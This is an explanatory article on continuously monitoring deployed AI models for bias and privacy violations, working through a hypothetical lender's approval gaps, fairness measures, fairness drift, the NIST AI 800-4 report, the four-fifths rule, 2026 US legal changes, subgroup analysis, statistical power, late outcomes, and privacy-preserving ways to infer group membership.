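# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI models for bias and privacy violations

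## Why a model is watched after release, and the terms needed

Continuous monitoring of an AI model means running a second program, a monitor, alongside a model already in use. The monitor checks the model's inputs, outputs or decisions as they occur and reports when they cross a set limit. Software teams have long monitored servers for crashes and slow responses, but those checks can miss a model that rejects more and more applicants of one race or reveals a stranger's medical details, because neither failure produces an error message. Bias monitors look for discrimination based on a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination), and privacy monitors look for personal data disclosed to someone who should not receive it.

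A hypothetical lender's model decides 800 loan applications a week from group A and 200 from group B. At launch it approves 60% of both. Later it still approves 60% of group A but only 50% of group B. The gap, the difference between two groups in a chosen rate, has grown from zero to 0.10. The lender's tolerance, the largest gap it does not treat as a violation, is 0.05. Total approvals have fallen only from 600 a week to 580, which a manager could easily put down to chance. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing risk models in medicine, warns that fairness can worsen after release while overall performance figures look stable.

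An audit is an examination of a model at one time, so its findings can become outdated. Auditors can interview staff, read documentation and run tests too slow or costly to repeat every day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, recommends examining governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, because they change slowly, and using automated monitoring to check a model's behaviour and configuration all the time. The term "audit" is not always limited to periodic examinations, though. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses "continuous audit" for risk assessments that software performs on an ongoing basis, which is close to monitoring.

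### Three measures of fairness

Whether the lender has a bias problem depends on which rate it compares across groups. Here, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and requires the model to approve the same share of them in each group. That share is the true positive rate:

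P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who would not repay. The share of them that the model wrongly approves is the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced the definitions of equal opportunity and equalized odds. The lender's figures of 60% and 50% measure only demographic parity, and the lender can compute them the day it decides. It can't compute the other two measures until it knows who repays.

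If a model has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in groups A and B, each group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of the group that would repay. The two approval rates therefore differ by (p for A − p for B) × (TPR − FPR). If the shares differ, the approval rates can be equal only when TPR equals FPR. Such a model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, so no useful model can satisfy all three measures when the shares differ.

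*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this proof and illustrates it with a hypothetical mortgage bank. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, as do a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. Suppose the model selects 70% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not, in both groups. Equalized odds holds, but the model selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. A different model could select 30% of each group and still select 70% of those who repay in each. Its false positive rate would be 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young ones.

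That second model satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, even though the groups repay at very different rates. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds as a whole but can coexist with either half of it.

### How a model that passed its audit becomes discriminatory

The lender's gap could open even if nobody changes the model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies what happens when the share of good outcomes changes in one group and nothing else does. If the lender's model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and at launch two thirds of each group's applicants would repay, the formula above gives an approval rate of 60% for each group. If a large employer of group B then closes and the share of B's applicants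 who would repay falls to one half, B's approval rate falls to 50%.

Equalized odds still holds in this example, while the gap in approvals is twice the tolerance. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this result is close to unavoidable, because a model that is better than chance can keep demographic parity through such a shift only if the changes in the two groups stand in one exact ratio. Their finding that equalized odds survives the shift assumes that, within each group, the model's input data for people who would repay has the same distribution as before, and likewise for people who would not. A recession that changed how sound borrowers' bank statements look would break this assumption, and the error rates could then drift too.

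Sometimes the operator deliberately changes the population a model is applied to. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model that predicts suicidal behaviour at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the centre began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the median rose to 136. Among the original patients it was 22. These figures measure usefulness, not bias, but they show how much a model's performance can depend on which patients it is applied to. Davis and colleagues use "fairness drift" for performance that deteriorates unequally across groups, a problem that researchers later traced through eleven years of Veterans Affairs records. More broadly, the term means any change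 over time in the gap between groups after deployment.

A model's decisions can also change the population it evaluates. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that lends to eligible people in two groups at equal rates. If the poorer group contains many borrowers at high risk of default, the policy may cause many defaults there and lower the group's average credit score further. A one-time test of the lending rule would not detect this problem.

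Retraining a model can also change the gaps in its prediction errors between groups. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study how reliably an auditor can tell whether a gap grew or shrank. They compare the updated model with a frozen copy of the original on the same cases. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true change 95% of the time did so in an estimated 92.20% of cases under one common method and 84.55% under another. A lender that retrains its model to close a gap could therefore be too confident that it has succeeded.

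Finally, the model may belong to a supplier, who can change or withdraw it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested language models as venture capital investors, giving them start-up pitches and founder profiles, and returned to them a year later. Only one was still offered under its 2025 identifier, and the paper reports that a model can change even while its name stays the same. It calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object." *Silent Updates* (2026) describes a legal consequence, which is that the model a company names in its compliance documents may not be the one its supplier is now serving. A customer who notices the change may have little power to correct it. Davis and colleagues note that licences for proprietary hospital models can forbid the hospital to recalibrate or retrain them.

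### The parts of a monitor

Monitoring starts with a log, a record of what the model did. Each entry in the lender's log would hold the time, the model version, the application and the decision, with a field for the repayment outcome to be added later. The lender also needs group data, because it can't calculate the gap between groups A and B without knowing, or estimating, which group each applicant belongs to.

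It computes the measured quantity from these. For the lender, this might be the gap in approval rates over a window, which is the batch of recent decisions used for each figure, such as one week's decisions. It compares the result with a baseline, the period or dataset that defines normal behaviour. Here the baseline is the launch period, when the gap was zero.

A detector then tests whether the figure reflects a real change. Comparing the weekly gap with 0.05 works poorly for small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds flag small groups because of noise and miss real disparities in large ones. Every detector trades off false alarms, which occur when the true gap has not crossed the limit, against detection delay, the time between the start of a violation and the alarm.

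The alarm should reach a person and include enough detail to act on, including which groups and weeks are affected and how large the gap is. The response may be to repair faulty data, return to an earlier version of the model, retrain it or restrict its use. If the recipient lacks the authority to do these things, the response starts with escalation, which means passing the alarm to people who can restrict, stop or report the system.

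In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software largely handles observation, detection and notification, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. Evidence that monitoring works is limited. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests done offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

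Most fairness monitors are passive, meaning they issue warnings but don't change the model's decisions. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built monitors of this kind for a simulated bank in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025). After each loan decision, the monitor takes less than a millisecond to update its estimate of the bias so far, which includes a margin of error. It needs no access to the model's inner workings, so an outside watchdog could run it.

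An active monitor, often called a shield, changes decisions as they happen. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) studies shields and cites earlier ones that guarantee a fair sequence of decisions at fixed intervals. At the lender, a shield might turn some of group B's refusals into approvals to keep the gap within 0.05. Henzinger and colleagues say their own enforcement tools require the exact probabilities of the decision-maker's inputs and outputs, which an operator in a changing market is unlikely to have.

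### Kinds of privacy failure

A gap between groups shows up only across many decisions, so no single refusal proves it. A personal data leak occurs when a model discloses information about a person to someone who should not receive it, and one output can be enough. Where a monitor has to look for a leak depends on where the data came from and where it went.

A model discloses training data when it reproduces personal details it was trained on, such as a phone number or a passage from a medical record. The person concerned may never have used or heard of the system. To confirm the leak, an investigator has to match the output against the training data, which customers of an outside supplier usually cannot see.

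Data that one user enters after release, in a conversation or an uploaded file, can also appear in another user's session. The cause may be the model or a fault in the surrounding software, such as a shared memory store that mixes up accounts. A monitor therefore has to track which user's session each piece of data came from.

A system can also send data it is allowed to hold to the wrong recipient. A clinic's assistant program might correctly retrieve a patient's file, then email it to the patient's employer instead of the insurer. The message is accurate and looks routine. A filter that searches text for names and diagnoses would find them in the proper email too, so the monitor needs rules about who may receive which data.

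### NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official account of the difficulties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the team wrote the report, held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere puts the total at over 250. The team also expanded an initial set of 23 papers to 87 by following citations and taking suggestions from attendees. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring.

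| Category | What it measures | An example at the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Predictions of repayment grow less accurate for group B |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | A server fault deletes part of the decision log |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Loan officers overrule the model more often for one group |
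| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | An outsider tries to extract applicants' records |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | The approval gap breaches anti-discrimination law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Refusals depress group B's credit scores over several years |

Bias and privacy each span several categories, as the lender's examples suggest, so an organisation that assigned one team to each category could end up with nobody responsible for bias or privacy as a whole.

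Several of the barriers make bias harder to monitor. Reliable outcome data often arrives late, costs too much or never comes, which hampers measurement of equal opportunity and equalized odds far more than measurement of demographic parity. Attendees wanted to know how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger action. They described logs scattered across separate systems, and suppliers who release new features faster than customers can check them. They also wanted to know what kinds of people use a system, such as children or doctors, without collecting data that identifies anyone.

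The main privacy barrier to monitoring is that it can itself violate people's privacy. Attendees asked how to review system logs without intruding on the privacy of the people recorded in them. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the timestamps and activity details in an incident report could help a third party identify a user, even when the user's identifier doesn't reveal who they are. Activity logs may also contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent, which limits what it can show an outside investigator.

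The NIST document lists what practitioners find hard, based on notes rather than recordings. It does not estimate how often any barrier causes a monitor to fail in practice, or settle how monitoring and auditing should relate. Still, its lists point to a direct conflict for the lender. The bias monitor cannot compute a gap without knowing each applicant's group, but every field added to the log is more personal data that could leak.

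## Choosing the measure, the groups and the limit

Before collecting any of this data, the lender has to choose which rate to compare, which groups to compare it between, and how large a gap should raise an alarm. Mistakes here are hard to notice because a monitor with the wrong settings raises no alarm, just as it would if there were no problem.

### Starting from the harm

Because the fairness measures conflict, the operator has to decide which one matters most. *KAISEN* bases this choice on the decision a score leads to, comparing the harm to people the model wrongly passes over with the harm to people it wrongly flags.

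A sepsis warning system alerts hospital staff when a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. A false alarm leads to extra blood tests and unnecessary antibiotics, but a missed case can be fatal. Research cited in *KAISEN* links each hour of delay in treating septic shock to a fall in survival of about 7.6%. The monitor should therefore compare the share of true cases in each group that triggered no alert (the missed-case rate), at a fixed alarm rate. Without a fixed alarm rate, a hospital could eliminate missed cases by alerting on everyone, and its staff would soon ignore the alerts.

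Doctors use the predicted probability of death in hospital when they allocate intensive care or talk to a family about the goals of treatment, so the probability itself has to be right. The model must be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk should die. A model can rank the patients in a group perfectly and still be badly calibrated for that group. If only 40% of the patients given a 60% risk die, some families will discuss the goals of treatment too early. Average errors can hide poor calibration in part of the probability range. In *KAISEN*'s synthetic data, the average calibration error within groups was about 0.07, but the error in the worst part of the range averaged 0.34.

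In lending, a refusal does the most visible harm, so the gap in approval rates between groups is a sensible first alarm. But the gap doesn't show whether the model made a mistake, so the lender also needs to know what share of sound borrowers it approves in each group. A higher approval rate isn't always a benefit either, since a loan that someone can't repay leaves them with debt and a damaged credit record.

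### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit on a gap comes from US employment. In 1978 federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule and also requires the difference between the two rates to be statistically significant, meaning at least 1.96 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation).

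The lender's ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83, so it passes. Its gap of 0.10 is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the lender would fail the rule only if group B's approval rate fell below 48%. The lender's own tolerance of 0.05 is much stricter.

A ratio also behaves differently from a gap when approvals are very rare or very common. Approval rates of 5% and 3.9% fail the four-fifths rule with a gap of only 0.011, while rates of 95% and 77% pass it with a gap of 0.18. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the rule as a difference of 0.2 instead of a ratio, which would let group B's approval rate fall to 40%.

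Even in US employment, the rule is guidance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, but acknowledges that under Title VII it can issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). A low ratio may lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Outside US employment, 0.8 is only a convention. European Union law on indirect discrimination, for example, sets no fixed ratio. A lender that uses 0.8 because it is the default in its software hasn't explained why a smaller disparity is acceptable.

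### What the law asks in 2026

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others and has no legitimate justification. An approval gap is mainly evidence of disparate impact, and in 2026 the federal government largely stopped treating disparate impact as unlawful.

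The change most relevant to the lender is a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, reversing a reading that regulators had held since 1977. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. It has allowed them under the federal employment statute, and a plurality of justices accepted them for age discrimination. It has also allowed them under the federal housing statute, so a mortgage lender may still face a claim under housing law.

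The CFPB's new ECOA rule took effect on July 21, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with it. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules of their own.

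Employment law is moving the same way. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them, including in the Uniform Guidelines. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race by making them liable for unequal results regardless of intent.

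The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The EEOC separately plans to rescind interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule yet.

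Private lawsuits continue. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Black job seeker's case against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. He says companies using the software turned him down for more than 100 positions. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law, because it does screening its clients would otherwise do themselves.

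The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, but a company can't rely on a draft to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems while standards and guidance are completed. The new date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring is December 2027.

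The lender's federal regulator might therefore not be interested in the gap of 0.10, but the lender could still lose a case over it in a state court. It would be wise to record which law or policy each limit serves, so that staff know which limits to revisit when the law changes.

### How the choice of groups can hide bias

Suppose the lender offers car loans and home improvement loans and approves 60% of group A's applicants for each. Group B has 100 applicants for each type, and the lender approves 80% of those who want car loans but only 40% of those who want home improvement loans. It therefore approves 60% of group B overall, so the total gap is zero, even though group B's home improvement applicants face a gap of 0.20.

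Totals can also show a gap between groups when approval rates for each product are equal. Suppose the lender approves 80% of car loans and 40% of home improvement loans, whichever group the applicant belongs to. If half of group A's applicants and three quarters of group B's want home improvement loans, and the rest want car loans, the lender approves 60% of A and 50% of B. The gap of 0.10 comes entirely from what people applied for. The lender may still need to justify its stricter standard for home improvement loans, but retraining the model to treat the groups alike would not address the cause of the gap.

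Bommasani and colleagues, at Stanford and two other universities, found the first problem on a large scale. They obtained records from pymetrics, which scores job applicants on how they play online games and recommends whether employers should consider them. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company's own researchers had already checked the models and found no group below the four-fifths limit. Outside researchers funded by the company had also inspected seven models and reported that they were built to avoid adverse impact.

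Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately, because discrimination is assessed job by job under US guidelines. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 10.62% showed adverse impact against them, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

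Adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions. Grouping positions by occupation was enough to hide it in almost every occupation.

These figures are corrected for disparities that some of the hundreds of tests would find by chance. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. The true extent could also be greater than reported, because most applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions with too few who did. The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and it can't establish whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well. But it shows that a monitor that tracks only a single company-wide figure can miss disparities affecting thousands of people.

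Monitoring every product, branch and combination of attributes, such as older women in group B, is difficult because each division leaves fewer people to measure in each group.

### How small a gap the monitor can find

Even if the model and the population stay the same, approval rates vary from week to week because different people apply. For the lender's gap, the standard error is:

SE = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 800 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.039

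The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.08. A measured gap of 0.10 therefore has a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes zero but includes values within the tolerance.

If the true gap is 0.10, the lender will find a gap significantly different from zero in about 72% of weeks. Showing that the gap exceeds 0.05 requires a measured gap of about 0.13, which will occur in only a quarter of weeks. The lender could instead ignore the margin and raise an alarm whenever the measured gap passes 0.05. That would catch the violation in about 90% of weeks, but it would also raise a false alarm about group B in one week out of ten if the true approval rates were equal.

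The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a test will find with a chosen probability, usually 80%. For a test of whether the gap differs from zero, it is (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. The table assumes that the lender receives 800 applications a week from group A and normally approves 60% of applicants in every group.

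| Compared with group A | Applicants a week | 95% margin, one week | Minimum detectable gap, one week | Four weeks | Thirteen weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of group B | 200 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Half of group B | 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| A small subgroup | 20 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For the subgroup of 20, the lender needs about ten weeks of decisions to find a gap of 0.10 reliably. But a longer window delays the alarm because it mixes new decisions with old ones.

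The problem is worse for missed cases, because only people who have the condition count. In *KAISEN*'s synthetic data, the largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 0.113, but the smallest age group had only about 30 true cases, so the smallest detectable gap was 0.33. The tests found no significant age gap in any of 16 diseases. *KAISEN* points out that this is not evidence that the model treated the age groups alike. A monitor should report "too little data" separately from "no gap found", or the groups it measures least precisely will appear to be treated most fairly.

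Ferrara and colleagues calculate how much evidence their test needs to find discrimination against a small group. If a model refuses 40% of people overall, at least eight people in a group of ten must be refused. If it refuses 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, even if all of them are refused. The method uses a standard significance test when every count of approvals and refusals is at least 30. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and narrows them down using the observed decisions.

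They present this significance test as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds. It deals with the noise in small groups, but it shows only whether a gap differs from zero. A lender with a million applicants in each group would find a gap of 0.002 significant. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap matters, so a monitor needs both a tolerance and a significance test.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

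Suppose the lender needs a year to learn who repays. If its model starts refusing creditworthy applicants from group B in January, the lender will get its first direct evidence the following January, after about 10,000 more applications from that group.

Waiting solves only part of the problem, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate the share of approved borrowers who repaid, but not the true positive rate, which also depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid. The table compares the earlier example, in which a large employer of group B closes, with one in which the model starts refusing applicants who would have repaid.

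| Group B | At launch | A large employer closes | The model turns against sound borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Sound borrowers approved | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Unsound borrowers approved | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All applicants approved | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 89% | 80% | 87% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 33% | 20% | 47% |

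At first the lender sees only the approval rate, which is the same in both cases. A year later it also sees how many approved borrowers repaid. That number hardly changes when the model becomes unfair, but falls noticeably when the model still treats sound borrowers as it did before. A monitor that tracked only the repayment of approved loans would therefore raise the alarm in the wrong case.

In the meantime, the lender can track each group's scores and input data. If employment records for group B suddenly arrive blank, perhaps because a data feed broke, the lender can find out within days. Missed payments in the first three months give an early, imperfect sign of who will default. Experienced loan officers can also review a sample of refusals without seeing the model's score, although they may have biases of their own.

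The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to approve a few at random. If the lender approved 5% of group B's refusals, it would make about 260 such loans in a year, enough to measure their repayment rate to within about six percentage points and easily distinguish 20% from 47%. But if the employer's closure was the real cause, four fifths of those borrowers would default, at serious cost to them and the lender. Credit records show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, but only for those whom another lender accepted.

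Evidence about hiring has the same gap. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they compared recommendation rates instead of errors. Such a comparison can justify an investigation, even when it can't settle the result.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A model with an unfair objective can also pass monitoring that measures everything correctly. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu report that a measure closer to need would have raised the share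 of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A monitor would have found the disparity only by comparing the health of patients with equal scores. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have shown little wrong, since the algorithm predicted costs well. Comparing selection rates would not have helped either, because Black patients made up about an eighth of the people in the study but 17.7% of those selected, so they already appeared over-represented.

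A monitor could make that comparison routinely if its designers gave it a second outcome that is closer to the real goal than the one the model predicts. For the health algorithm, this could be the number of chronic conditions each patient has. The monitor would raise an alarm when one group was consistently sicker than another at the same score. Similarly, a lender whose model predicts profit could check whether borrowers with equal scores repay at equal rates. The second outcome may also be biased. For example, patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses. Designers therefore need to write down why they chose the outcome and review the choice regularly.

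Some objections to a system's objective can't be turned into another measurement. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy, and that a clean audit may then make the policy seem more legitimate than it is. They want audits to establish who chose the objective, what alternatives those people considered and whether affected people can contest decisions. Monitoring can help with the last question by tracking how often each group appeals and how often its appeals succeed. People with the power to change the objective should decide whether the system should pursue it at all.

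## Obtaining group data and logs without creating a new privacy risk

Whichever measure the lender chooses, it needs to know which applicants belong to group B, and the law often stops it from finding out. In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex, although they must ask when someone applies for a mortgage on their home. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits most uses of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. These laws guard against the risk that a list of applicants' ethnic origins could leak or that a loan officer could use it to discriminate.

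### Asking people

Where the law allows organizations to ask people their race or ethnicity, few people answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated theirs in a voluntary survey. At that rate, the lender would get answers from 48 applicants a week in group A and 12 in group B, and would need about 20 weeks of decisions to reliably detect a gap of 0.10.

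The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. If refused applicants in group B answered half as often as everyone else, group B's approval rate among respondents would be 67%, higher than group A's 60%. LinkedIn tried to correct for such differences statistically. The corrected figures showed the direction of bias correctly, but its size was hard to estimate.

An independent organisation, often called a trusted third party, can ask for these details instead. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for hiring, because job seekers may feel unable to refuse an employer, which would make their consent invalid under the GDPR. In the proposed design, candidates can give their details on the third party's website after they learn whether they got the job, and the employer never finds out who did. Asking after the decision makes consent freer,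 but it also lets the decision influence who answers, which could explain the lender's 67%.

People's willingness to share data also depends on who asks and why. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe, who trusted research centres more than commercial companies. They put privacy risks first when asked directly what mattered to them, but gave more weight to the fairness goal and the payment when choosing between imaginary schemes. Surprisingly, they preferred schemes that requested more data, perhaps because they thought their data would contribute more. The survey didn't test how many would hand over real data after a job rejection.

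### Inferring group from name and address

If the lender can't ask, it can estimate. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines US census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to give the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Researchers developed it to study disparities in health care, and US regulators later used it in lending. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

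P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r who live in that area. The sum runs over every group r′, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A, and that 0.4% of everyone in group B and 0.1% of everyone in group A live in the applicant's postal area. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 63%, up from 30% based on the surname alone.

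BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is often false. When LinkedIn compared versions of the method against its members' self-reported race or ethnicity, leaving out the address slightly improved the overall score but worsened estimates for smaller groups, which are often the ones a bias monitor most needs to identify. The method also needs detailed census tables with agreed categories, and Osoba and colleagues doubt that most EU countries could supply them.

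The lender can estimate the gap in approval rates from these probabilities by using a cutoff, for example by treating everyone above 50% as a member of group B. Or it can use weights, so that this applicant counts as 0.63 of a person in group B and 0.37 in group A. LinkedIn uses weights, partly because it doesn't want to assign a race to anyone. Weights understate the gap when names and addresses reveal little about race. If every applicant had the same probabilities, the two weighted approval rates would be identical however unfair the model was.

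### How labelling errors change the gap

Suppose the lender assigns each applicant to a group and gets 20% of each group wrong, regardless of whether the model approved them.

| | Really in A | Really in B | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 640 | 40 | 384 + 20 = 404 | 59.4% |
| Labelled B | 160 | 160 | 96 + 80 = 176 | 55.0% |

The true gap of 0.10 is measured as 0.044, below the tolerance of 0.05. Group A is four times as large as group B, so misclassified people from group A make up half of those labeled "B". A longer window won't help, because more data would only bring the measured gap closer to 0.044.

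If the lender knows its error rates, it can correct for them:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "A" labels that are right + share of "B" labels that are right − 1)

Here the factor is 0.94 + 0.50 − 1, or 0.44, and dividing 0.044 by 0.44 gives back 0.10. The division also increases the one-week margin of error from 0.08 to about 0.15. The lender would need nearly four times as many applicants to reach its old precision.

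The correction fails if the errors are related to the decisions, as they easily can be with BISG. Members of group B who live in wealthy, mixed areas are more likely to be labelled A, and may also have higher incomes and better chances of approval. Members of group A in poorer areas may be labelled B. Suppose the lender still mislabels 20% of each group, but the model approves 70% of the mislabelled people from B and 45% of everyone labelled B. If the true approval rates are still 60% and 50%, the measured gap would be 0.19, almost twice the real one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) found in US mortgage data that cutoffs generally exaggerated gaps, while weights tended to understate them.

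The lender could report bounds, the smallest and largest gaps consistent with its data, instead of a single corrected figure. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) showed how to calculate the tightest possible bounds, but even these can be very wide. If the lender knows only the totals in the table and makes no assumption about which mislabelled applicants the model approved, group B's true approval rate could be anything from 8% to 100%.

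Extra assumptions narrow the range. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimates that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. That range depends on an assumption about the direction of the errors, which the paper checks using voter records that state people's race. Even a small sample of applicants who have stated their group would let the lender check whether the errors are related to its decisions.

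### Computing a gap without seeing anyone's group

Secure multi-party computation lets organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to each other. One method is secret sharing. Suppose the third party codes group B as 1 and group A as 0. For an applicant from group B, it picks a random number, say 7,352, gives the lender 7,353 and keeps −7,352. It then deletes the original answer. Neither party can work out the applicant's group from its own number, but the two numbers add up to 1.

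To count approved applicants from group B, each side adds up its own numbers for everyone the model approved. The random parts cancel when the two totals are combined, leaving only the count. The protocol by He and colleagues adds steps that hide the lender's decisions from the third party. It also creates dummy entries for people who gave no answer, so their absence isn't visible.

They ran it on 1,778,532 job applications from a large European employment platform in about 46 minutes, fast enough for daily monitoring. But the platform itself acted as the third party, and the test used only age and gender, which candidates had already provided. The test showed that the computation works at scale, but it did not examine whether people would trust an outside body with information about their ethnicity. The protection also assumes that the two sides never pool their numbers.

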